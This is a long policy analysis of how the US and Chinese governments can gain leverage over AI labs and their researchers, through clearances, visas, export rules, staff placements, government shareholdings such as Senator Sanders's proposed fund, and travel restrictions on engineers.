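Anyone who works with classified information needs a security clearance. The employer has to sponsor the application, and investigators then examine the applicant's finances, foreign relatives and past conduct, which can take months. Non-citizens can normally get only limited access, and only if they have a rare skill the government needs.

When a lab takes on classified work, researchers without clearances cannot read its code, see its results, or help when a training run goes wrong. jhallard expects such barriers to slow a lab down. That seems right if the government were to classify the training of new models, but the slowdown is much smaller when a cleared team only adapts a finished model.

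Clearances also give officials power over individuals. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts rarely review an agency's reasons for refusing one. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos, lost his clearance in 1954 and with it his role as a government adviser. An AI researcher who lost a clearance today could still train commercial models for a very large salary. jhallard suggests that a government could make the threat of losing a clearance more serious by requiring clearances for some commercial AI work and then exempting the labs that cooperated, so that staff who could not get a clearance would move to those labs. This would probably require a new law.

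### Work visas

The think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker* has the best available figures on foreign-born AI researchers. It covers researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top-tier researchers working in the United States, 38 per cent took their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. The figures are a poor guide to how many people the government could threaten with losing a visa, because they cover conference authors rather than lab employees, and many of the foreign graduates will have become permanent residents or citizens. jhallard says only that "a meaningful share" of frontier lab staff hold visas or have dual citizenship.

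The two main visas for this work are the H-1B and the O-1. Technology companies are the biggest users of the H-1B, which lasts three years and can be extended for another three, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026). Congress caps new H-1B visas at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. Holders who lose their jobs normally have 60 days to find another sponsor or leave. The O-1 is for people of "extraordinary ability" and has no cap, so a leading researcher has a good chance of getting one.

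In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers who would get their approval through a consulate abroad (National Law Review, *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds*, 2026). A federal court in Massachusetts struck the fee down, and in July 2026 an appeals court refused to let the government collect it during the appeal (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Another trial court had found the fee lawful, and that case is also on appeal, according to the employment law firm Littler. In September 2026, while the courts were still blocking the fee, Trump renewed it to 21 September 2027. A separate order calls for more scrutiny of companies that lay off Americans while hiring H-1B workers (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026).

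Even if the government wins, the fee will matter little to labs that offer some researchers tens of millions of dollars. The exemptions may be more useful to officials. The 2025 proclamation let the homeland security secretary waive the fee for a person, a company or a whole industry in the national interest, so the government could waive it for cooperative labs and charge the others. jhallard describes similar favouritism in visa renewals, which would affect people who already work at the labs. Such favouritism would be risky, because a researcher who fears losing a visa can look for work in London or Toronto. jhallard thinks threatening these employees might do more damage than seizing a lab's hardware or code.

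### Deemed exports

Under the deemed export rule, a lab may need a licence before it shows controlled technology to, say, a Chinese engineer in its own office. The rule exempts permanent residents and refugees and does not cover published research.

The Commerce Department's export control list has no specific entry for model weights, because the department dropped the Biden-era one, and none for methods of training general-purpose models. Labs can therefore usually let foreign staff work on both without a licence. If the department listed training methods, a lab might need licences for much of its research staff, and officials could attach conditions to those licences.

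The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the department can act without a listed category. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and a longer restriction could have kept researchers from using a model they had helped to build. The lab would then have lost their work, and the government would not have gained any of it.

### Secrecy after leaving a lab

Researchers who leave a lab must still protect its trade secrets, and those who have held clearances must keep classified information secret for life. Prosecutors enforce these duties when there is evidence of copying. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while working with Chinese technology companies.

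A lab's confidentiality agreements do not entirely stop its employees from talking to the government. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The protection would not cover an engineer who gave an agency a training method because the agency wanted to use it.

### Technologists in government service

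The government has had more success recruiting technologists who volunteer, although few of them do frontier research in those roles. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil, then of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief. Three more joined in June 2026, none from a frontier lab. Members keep their civilian jobs and owe the Army at least 112 hours a year, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*. The U.S. Army (2026) reports that they have advised on munitions supply chains, autonomous systems and defences against drones.

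The Army has changed its account of how it handles conflicts of interest. Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reported that the first four executives would not withdraw from their companies' dealings with the Pentagon. An Army spokesperson said the four made no purchasing decisions. A year later, another spokesperson told Business Insider that recusal was mandatory in any matter affecting a member's financial interests. The Democracy Defenders Fund, a watchdog group, wants the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. Recusal is much harder to apply to strategic advice than to a particular contract. Sankar reportedly holds Palantir stock and options worth over $200 million, and general advice to buy more battlefield software could raise their value without anyone mentioning Palantir.

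The largest recruitment scheme is the US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in December 2025 to bring early-career engineers into federal agencies for two years. Its first cohort was supposed to have 1,000 members. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that about 500 had started work by mid-November, up from about 60 in June. The Pentagon has its own branch, War Force.

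OPM also wants more than 100 experienced managers from companies such as OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia to take unpaid leave for one or two years and work for a federal agency. They formally remain their company's employees and can keep stock that it awarded before the leave and that vests during it. Federal law forbids outside pay for government work, but the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel decided in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) that such stock generally does not count as outside pay, because the employee earned it beforehand.

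The Justice Department's opinion assumes that the managers will withdraw from anything affecting their company and will not make policy. It also uses a large, publicly traded company as its example and sets aside stock in start-ups, so its reasoning fits Microsoft better than OpenAI, which was still private at the time. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026) that his office would have refused to let someone with AI stock advise on AI. His concern is reasonable, because an OpenAI manager who withdrew from everything that affected OpenAI might have little left to do on a federal AI project.

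#### Anthropic's engineers at the National Security Agency

A small placement at the National Security Agency (NSA) gives the government something closer to a frontier lab's expertise. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt Mythos and support its use in offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. Curry (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* that the engineers show NSA staff how to use the model and build custom applications. It is unclear whether the engineers take part in operations. Anthropic presumably still employs and pays them.

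The placement passes on tacit knowledge much as the wartime radar programme did. It also depended on a volatile relationship, since the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a supply chain risk at the time. Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

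#### Who owns what they invent

Who owns an invention depends largely on who employs the inventor. The government normally owns what its employees, including military officers, invent in the course of their duties. This rule should cover Tech Force managers, but labs also commonly use employment contracts to claim inventions related to their business. An OpenAI manager who devised a better way to deploy models while at a federal agency could face claims from both employers, unless the leave agreement settled ownership. For Anthropic's engineers at the NSA, ownership depends on the company's contract with the agency, which is not public.

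### Why coercion might destroy a lab's value

jhallard argues that a government that coerces a lab can destroy the capability it wanted. The essay imagines that a court fight ends with Anthropic having to remove a model's refusals. At first the staff only slow down. They work fewer late nights, write more memos to protect themselves, and take twice as long as usual to deliver the model. Then three or four important people leave within a month. They are probably senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, because the order affects their work most and they can afford to resign. Their replacements have to learn systems that nobody has fully documented, which delays other projects too.

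The departures and the public fight then make investors worry about political risk. The lab has promised to buy billions of dollars' worth of computing on the assumption that it can keep raising money, so the government has to rescue it. In return, officials demand board seats and more classified work, which slow the lab further. Employees whose shares have lost value also leave, and the government ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind.

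This is a thought experiment, and each step depends on the one before. The part about staff is the most convincing, because jhallard knows the workforce firsthand. Many core researchers are already rich, and they care about a lab's mission and the problems they get to work on. But researchers who agreed with the government's aims would have no reason to slow down. No government is known to have forced a frontier lab to retrain a model against its will, so the closest evidence is disputes in which employees resisted their own company's decisions or supported another company.

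### Three cases of staff resistance

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract, and then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The protest worked with very few departures, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies, including Palantir, and Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. Google also became less tolerant of protest. In 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

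OpenAI's staff had much more power in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. The board had full legal authority over the company, but it reinstated Altman within five days, and most of the directors left. This is the best evidence that formal control of a lab can be of little use without its staff.

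The circumstances were unusually favourable, though. Almost everyone agreed, and Microsoft had computing capacity and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the crisis endangered their hopes of selling shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. A government would be a harder opponent than a small board. It could put pressure on the company offering the jobs, since the big cloud providers are also federal contractors.

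Employee action had less effect in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, and some filed a court brief. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware for OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. After criticism from both the public and its staff, OpenAI strengthened the wording on domestic surveillance within days but kept the agreement.

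Anthropic's experience counts against the prediction in jhallard's essay that a public confrontation with the government, together with prominent departures, would be enough to frighten investors. Anthropic had such a confrontation, but its valuation rose and it released Mythos and Fable 5 within months. Its managers had refused the Pentagon's terms, so employees who shared their view had no reason to resist the company. The Pentagon never compelled anyone to retrain Claude, so the dispute did not test whether staff would slow that work if ordered to do it.

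These three cases show that employees can stop a company from doing something when most of them object and have somewhere else to go. The cases are much weaker evidence that a lab would collapse under government pressure, because most employees stayed in all three.

### Automated research and staff leverage

The main counter-argument, which jhallard also makes, is that automation will weaken the staff's leverage. In the essay, jhallard expects labs to automate support, operations and finance first, then software engineering, and perhaps research itself. The automation of software engineering is well advanced, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs.

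AI's share of the research is harder to measure, because writing the code for an experiment is different from deciding which experiment to run. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in about 60 per cent of their work. More than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. Models have improved a lot since then. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic published an essay in June 2026 on how models were getting closer to improving themselves without human intervention. The essay is a company's assessment of its own technology, and we can't tell from it how many researchers the lab could lose without falling behind.

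If AI also takes over choosing experiments, employees will find it harder to resist by slowing down or leaving. An automated system will not slow down in protest at a contract, although a model may refuse a task. Power would also shift to executives, whom officials can pressure through board seats, regulation and personal liability. jhallard calls waiting for this to happen "nationalization by patience" and thinks it may be the most likely outcome in the long run.

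A government that waited might still depend on a few dozen people. jhallard concedes that the last 50 researchers at a lab might keep enormous leverage indefinitely. They could also organise a joint departure more easily than 700 people could, and if automation had made research faster, the lab would lose more from each month of disruption. But if labs automate those last jobs too, clearances and visas will give a government much less leverage, because few researchers will be left to influence. The government would then gain more from influence over a lab's executives, weights and computing capacity.

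## Government shares in AI companies

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who appoint its chief executive, so a government that wanted influence over a lab's executives could buy or demand shares. Shareholders also receive part of any dividends, and special shares can carry a board seat or a veto. But the model weights and methods belong to the company, and a shareholder has no right to copy them. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, a shareholder with a proper purpose can inspect some records, such as board minutes. A director can see much more but must generally keep it confidential. Owning shares also doesn't let a government stop researchers from leaving, since they can resign from a partly state-owned company as easily as from any other.

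### Intel and US Steel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 433.3 million new shares in the chipmaker Intel, about 9.9 per cent of the company, for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was grants that Intel had won under a 2022 law but not yet received, and the rest came from a programme to make secure chips for the military. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), the government has often taken stakes in return for funding that originally came with no ownership conditions.

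The Intel stake is passive. The government has no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It holds a warrant, an option to buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. The warrant makes selling the factories more expensive for the other shareholders. Intel warned investors that having the government as a large shareholder might hurt its foreign sales, which were 76 per cent of its revenue. An AI lab's foreign customers might worry even more, because they send it confidential documents.

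The US government's share in US Steel has almost no financial value but gives the government substantial power over the company. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, it gave the government a "golden share" that pays no dividends. US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfer production or jobs abroad, close certain plants early, or cut the $11 billion of investment that Nippon promised. The government can also appoint one director. In September 2025, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after the commerce secretary warned that President Trump would use his veto.

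A golden share in an AI lab could require the lab to get government consent before publishing its weights, moving research abroad or selling itself to a foreign buyer. Chinese authorities already hold small stakes of this kind in technology companies. The government could use such a share to block a lab's decisions, but not to ensure that the lab does its work well.

### Trump's "partnership" and OpenAI's 5 per cent

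The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted roughly 20 companies in which the Trump administration held shares, warrants or golden shares by June 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). On 5 June Trump suggested adding leading AI labs to the list. He told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", making the public a partner in the companies, and that people would then like AI better.

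Trump did not specify a percentage or type of share. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) cites a report by the news site NOTUS that officials and executives had discussed companies voluntarily handing over shares, with the returns funding, for example, a dividend to every household. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that there was no legal mechanism for this. Trump had ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) in February 2025, but according to Columbia Gorge News the government had still not set one up.

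OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025. In April 2026 the company published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI produces. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5 per cent stake in the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026).

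At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, the 5 per cent stake would have been worth about $43 billion, or about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of its value a year, each person would get about $6 annually. Altman has suggested that other AI companies make similar offers, which would raise the sum. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, co-host Sebastian Mallaby mentioned other possible motives, such as winning over Trump or securing government contracts. The goodwill could easily be worth more to OpenAI than the money would be to the public.

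The talks were at an early stage in July, and the government apparently still owned no part of OpenAI in early December.

### Senator Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would tax any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. The company would have to pay in newly issued shares until a public fund held half of its equity. A company with 100 million shares would therefore issue another 100 million to the fund. Existing investors would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

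The fund would receive half of every class of share, including any with extra votes. It would also get a new share for each one the company issued later, including those issued to staff. Labs compete for researchers partly by offering them shares, and under the bill each grant would dilute the other owners twice as much. A start-up below the $200 million threshold, or a lab in London, could grant shares without this extra dilution.

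A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members from lists that congressional leaders submitted, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would put as many directors as it could on each company's board. These directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of other shareholders. The commission could not use its votes to coordinate competing companies.

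The bill would also require companies to separate their AI business from their other businesses within 90 days. Google would have to spin off Google DeepMind, and a lab could no longer have a non-AI company as a shareholder or joint-venture partner. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone 1000 a Month* (2026) objects to these restrictions as well as to the tax. The restrictions could do more immediate damage to labs than the change of ownership, because labs depend on cloud companies for money and computing capacity.

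Senator Bernie Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay out 5 per cent a year, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The annual payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 a person. OpenAI would contribute about $426 billion of the $7 trillion, so most of it would have to come from other companies. The bill defines AI businesses broadly enough to include chipmakers and the owners of large data centres.

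It is less clear where the cash would come from. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell its shares, so dividends are the obvious source. But OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, according to internal documents that Lichtenberg cites, and companies that lose money rarely pay dividends. The commission could press profitable companies to pay more, which would leave them less to spend on research. If AI companies lost value, the fund would bear half the losses, though it would have paid nothing for its shares. This contradicts the claim by Sanders's office that the companies would bear the losses and the government would not.

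The bill had one sponsor and was still in the Senate Finance Committee in August, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) observed that it had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

The Senate campaign platform *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026) supports the bill but would give the public more control. The public would appoint or elect a majority (50 per cent plus one) of the directors at every frontier AI company, so the public's decision rights would not depend on its shareholding.

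### A bill that mentions nationalisation

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a seven-year programme at the Department of Energy to test advanced AI. According to the text on Congress.wiki, officials would also have to propose options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", if artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The energy secretary would send Congress a recommendation within 360 days of enactment.

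The bill asks for a study of nationalisation but would not authorise it. Its testing provisions would have a more immediate effect because, as FedScoop reported, developers would have to give the department information before deploying a system. The department could ask for training data, code and weights, which shareholders have no right to obtain. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50 (2025) recorded no further action by March 2026. It will lapse at the same time as Sanders's bill.

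### What 10 per cent and 50 per cent could decide

The power that comes with a stake depends on the company's voting rules. Suppose a lab has 90 million ordinary shares with one vote each, and its founders hold 10 million special shares with ten votes each. The founders own a tenth of the company but have 100 million of its 190 million votes, or 52.6 per cent.

If the government bought 10 million ordinary shares, it would own 10 per cent of the lab and have 5.3 per cent of the votes. The founders could still choose every director without the government's support.

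Under Sanders's bill, the lab would match its existing shares in each class by issuing 90 million ordinary and 10 million special shares to the public fund. The fund would then have 190 million of 380 million votes, or half, and the founders' share of the votes would fall to 26.3 per cent. If the fund received 100 million ordinary shares instead, it would still own half the company but would have only 34.5 per cent of the votes, the same as the founders.

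| Decision | Government owns 10% in ordinary shares | Fund owns half of every class |
|---|---|---|
| Electing directors | Founders can always outvote it | Fund wins if a few others support it or don't vote |
| Merger or change to the company's charter | Cannot block it | Can block it, but needs some support to pass it |
| Releasing a model | No vote | No direct vote, but can elect directors who oppose the release |
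| Copying the weights | No right | No right |
| Keeping researchers | No power | No power |

Under the bill, a company that underpaid would owe 60 per cent of its equity as a penalty, which would break the tie by giving the fund a majority.

OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware law lets shareholders with at least 2 per cent of such a company sue if directors fail to balance these interests. A government with 10 per cent could go to court over the reckless release of a model, though judges usually defer to directors who have considered the question properly.

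The non-profit OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also have special rights over their companies' boards. If a trust held special shares that elected three of a lab's five directors, a government with 10 per cent of the ordinary shares would have a small say over the other two. Under Sanders's bill, the fund would also get half of the trust's special shares. If the fund and the trust disagreed, neither could fill the three seats alone, and the sitting directors would normally stay. The bill, which is meant to increase public control, could therefore weaken a body that exists to put the public's interests before investors'.

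### Sharing the gains

The bill's rationale is that AI gets its value from humanity's books, code, art and research, so the public should share in the wealth. Its main model is Alaska's oil fund, which paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. The bill also quotes Anthropic's support for a sovereign wealth fund. One advantage of shares over a tax on profits is that the government can acquire them before a company makes a profit, and benefit if the company later becomes enormously valuable.

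A government can share in AI companies' profits without owning shares in them. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), the policy analyst Adam Thierer suggests broad-based taxes as an alternative. If the aim is only to raise revenue, taxes seem simpler and legally safer, although the money might arrive much later.

*Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) reports that the legal scholar Ilya Somin considers Sanders's plan unconstitutional. He argues that taking half of a company's stock is confiscation, and that calling it a tax does not remove the duty to pay compensation. The government could answer that courts very rarely treat a tax as a taking, and that investors would keep all their shares. But diluting a shareholding by half costs its owner about as much as taking half of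 it. The company also could not pay in cash, which makes the levy look more like a way to acquire a company for free than a way to raise revenue. Somin probably has the better argument, though the courts have never considered a tax quite like this one.

A voluntary transfer would avoid the takings problem, but Huddleston and DeHaven, who work at the Cato Institute, doubt that it would be truly voluntary, because AI companies depend on the government for contracts, data centre approvals and lenient antitrust enforcement. They also argue that Trump's earlier stakes set a precedent for Sanders, because once the government owns shares in private companies, the only question left is who uses that power and for what. This seems right politically, but in law a negotiated purchase of Intel shares does little to justify taking half of another company without payment.

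### Public control and its dangers

Sanders wants the fund to block decisions that would harm the public, which is the best reason to want votes as well as money. A regulator could block them too, but directors learn about a training run or a planned release while there is still time to change it, and they can object to things that no law forbids.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalisation would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion" already under way and could lead to mass surveillance and the rewriting of history. His warning applies much more to a large voting stake than to a passive 5 per cent stake. Sanders's bill tries to limit the president's influence by allowing him to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection may be weak, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of other independent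 agencies while they challenged their removal in court.

Even a passive stake creates conflicts of interest. If the government had owned part of Anthropic in June 2026, its restriction on Fable 5 would have reduced the value of its own shares. If it had owned part of OpenAI but not Anthropic, the restriction would have hurt its investment's main rival. Either way, people would have had reason to doubt that security was the only motive. The separate non-voting fund that Kalash recommends would reduce this problem if it invested in every large lab, but the fund would still benefit if officials were lenient with those labs and hindered newcomers.

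Thierer objects more broadly that markets discover which ideas work through constant competition, and that officials who part-owned AI companies would end up deciding which firms and technical approaches deserved support. Huddleston and DeHaven recall that commentators once thought Yahoo had won the search market and that MySpace might keep its monopoly. But a fund that took the same percentage of every large company would not have to choose among them. The objection is stronger against a stake in one chosen company, such as the stake OpenAI offered.

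### Taking over labs that investors abandon

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose public ownership for a different situation, in which investors have given up on the AI companies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they argue that the companies may never earn a lasting profit because frontier models cost a lot to train, lose their value within months and face free competitors. Under their plan, the government would turn the companies' research and product work into public laboratories under congressional oversight, and local or regional utilities would run the computing. The public would keep useful technology, and the labs could stop duplicating one another's training runs.

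This plan would avoid much of the takings problem, because the government could buy a failing company cheaply. The journalist Spencer Ackerman rejects paying the owners at all. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he wants to take AI companies under the Defense Production Act, but the Act no longer allows seizure.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders's plan is weaker on staff. They call the labs' scientists and engineers remarkably talented, but they would put them on civil service pay and let anyone dissatisfied leave. The general federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year. A crash would reduce what other labs could offer, but Google and Meta could still use their large advertising profits to hire the best people. The government would do better to copy the national laboratories more closely, because contractors run most of them and their scientists are not on the civil service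 scale.

The plan also depends on a collapse that had not happened when the plan appeared on Schneier's blog in August 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue had approached $47 billion in May, and the company was on course for its first profitable quarter.

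## How China controls AI staff, technology and ownership

China's government can stop a company's researchers from leaving the country, which a shareholder cannot do. In 2026 it reportedly began requiring some leading AI staff at private companies to get permission before travelling abroad. It also published new rules on who may leave the country and on taking technology abroad, and ordered Meta to give up a start-up that Meta had already bought. It did this without taking ownership of the labs, most of which still belong to private shareholders.

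### Permission to travel

Chinese state-owned companies commonly hold their senior executives' passports, and the government has for years restricted travel by nuclear scientists and prominent university researchers. Engineers at private companies had more freedom. Some had to report their trips but did not necessarily have to wait for approval. In March 2025 the authorities reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States for fear of data leaks, technology theft and poaching, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

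The advice has since become a requirement for some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. They now need official approval before they go abroad, according to a May 2026 Bloomberg report, reprinted by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026). Officials choose them for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and neither the industry ministry nor the two companies responded to its questions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the requirement covers dozens of people or thousands.

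On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies also need approval to travel abroad, even for a short trip, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already informed several specialists. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, adds that travel is not banned outright and that the approval requirement may not apply to every listed person's family. The sources are again anonymous, and because both reports come from one news organisation, the second does not independently confirm the first. The requirement would have a plausible motive, since researchers whose families remain in China have a strong reason to return from a conference abroad.

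### The exit rules of 15 September

Under a regulation from the State Council, China's cabinet, the commerce ministry and other central departments can bar some Chinese citizens from leaving the country. The power comes from one paragraph of Article 4, which covers citizens who violate export controls, rules on technology trade or other regulations in ways that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security", in the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Most of the regulation's 19 articles deal with visa fraud, safety warnings and agencies that arrange travel documents. The State Council announced the text on 31 July, in Xinhua's *受权发布丨国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), and the rules took effect on 15 September.

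The paragraph sets no time limit on the ban, whereas bans for visa fraud or crimes abroad last between six months and three years. Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. But they can withhold this notice if it might affect national security. A case about technological security could easily qualify, so an engineer might learn of the ban only at the airport.

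Specialists disagree about how broadly the paragraph applies. Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, say it requires an actual violation, that nobody can be banned from leaving merely for having a certain job or employer, and that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, says in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026) that there is a clear legal basis for banning people who might endanger national security, even if they have broken no export rule. The wording supports Song and Guan. However, a law in force since 2013 already lets central departments block the exit of anyone who may endanger national security and interests, so the broad power CISTEC describes exists anyway.

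The violation requirement may also protect engineers less than it seems to. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access or even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. They single out cases in which a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor, and an engineer could hardly do either without discussing technical matters.

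Chinese officials have put little public emphasis on this. At a press briefing, they said the regulation was mainly about citizens' safety abroad, foreigners' entry and travel agencies, according to Song and Guan. Asia Times nevertheless presents it as a way to stop experienced engineers from leaking know-how. In the news agency AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), the political scientist Chong Ja Ian said outsiders would learn how China applied the rules only "after there are cases of implementation".

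| Travel measure | Whom it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against visiting the US, March 2025 | AI founders, executives and researchers | Press reports |
| Approval before foreign travel, reported May 2026 | Selected staff at private AI firms | Unnamed sources |
| Exit bans for technology-related violations, September 2026 | Any Chinese citizen | Published regulation |
| Approval for relatives, reported September 2026 | Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives | Unnamed sources |

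The published regulation does not explain the reported approval lists. 吳 treats it as the legal basis for the later restrictions, including those on families, but a researcher's child would presumably not violate an export control by going on holiday to Thailand. If Bloomberg's reports are accurate, officials are relying on the older law, on unpublished instructions, or on people's reluctance to refuse. The difference matters to the people affected because they can at least try to appeal a formal ban.

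### Export controls on algorithms

China has restricted exports of some AI technology since August 2020, when the US government was trying to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell TikTok's American business. The commerce and science ministries began requiring export licences for personalised recommendation algorithms and several technologies for processing speech and text. A company has to apply before it begins substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer and again after it signs a contract, so officials can stop a sale before the buyer has learned much about the technology. In September 2025, a Chinese official announced that the TikTok settlement would include a licence to use TikTok's algorithm, which allowed ByteDance to keep ownership of it.

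It is less clear how these controls apply to general-purpose models. The government has so far let DeepSeek and another Chinese lab, Moonshot, publish model weights that anyone in the world can download, even though their engineers' holidays are restricted. Officials may think that the ability to build the next model, which depends partly on tacit knowledge, is worth more than a copy of the current one. They may also want foreigners to depend on Chinese models. The Cairo Review argues that the American restriction on Fable 5 gives users abroad an extra reason to choose open Chinese models, because Washington cannot cut off access to them.

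The policy may be changing. Talks about curbing overseas access to Chinese models reportedly took place in July 2026, though talks are much weaker evidence of policy than a published rule. A limit could work for models that foreigners use through a Chinese company's servers, or for unpublished weights. It would have no effect on copies that people abroad already hold, and it would make Chinese models less attractive to anyone who had chosen them for their reliability.

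### Manus and the $2 billion sale

The Chinese government's dispute with Meta over Manus is the clearest example of a state stopping the transfer of both AI staff and AI technology. Manus makes an AI agent that can write code and do other complex tasks by itself. It built the agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so it was not a frontier lab. Meta was mainly buying a product, its customers and the team that made it.

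Manus had left China before Meta bought it. The company moved to Singapore in July 2025, and its parent, Butterfly Effect, re-incorporated there, according to Quartz (2026). Manus reportedly took about 40 core technical staff and laid off most of its other employees in China. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that by the end of the year the company had annual recurring revenue of $100 million, growing by 20 per cent a month.

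Meta completed its purchase of Manus in late December for around $2 billion, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). Meta started to build Manus's technology into its chatbots and planned to keep Manus as an independent business. On 8 January, China's commerce ministry said it and other departments would examine the deal. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency, opened a security review the same month.

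In March, six months before the new exit rules took effect, the authorities barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. The bans, first reported by the Financial Times, could work only because both founders were in China at the time, even though their company was in Singapore.

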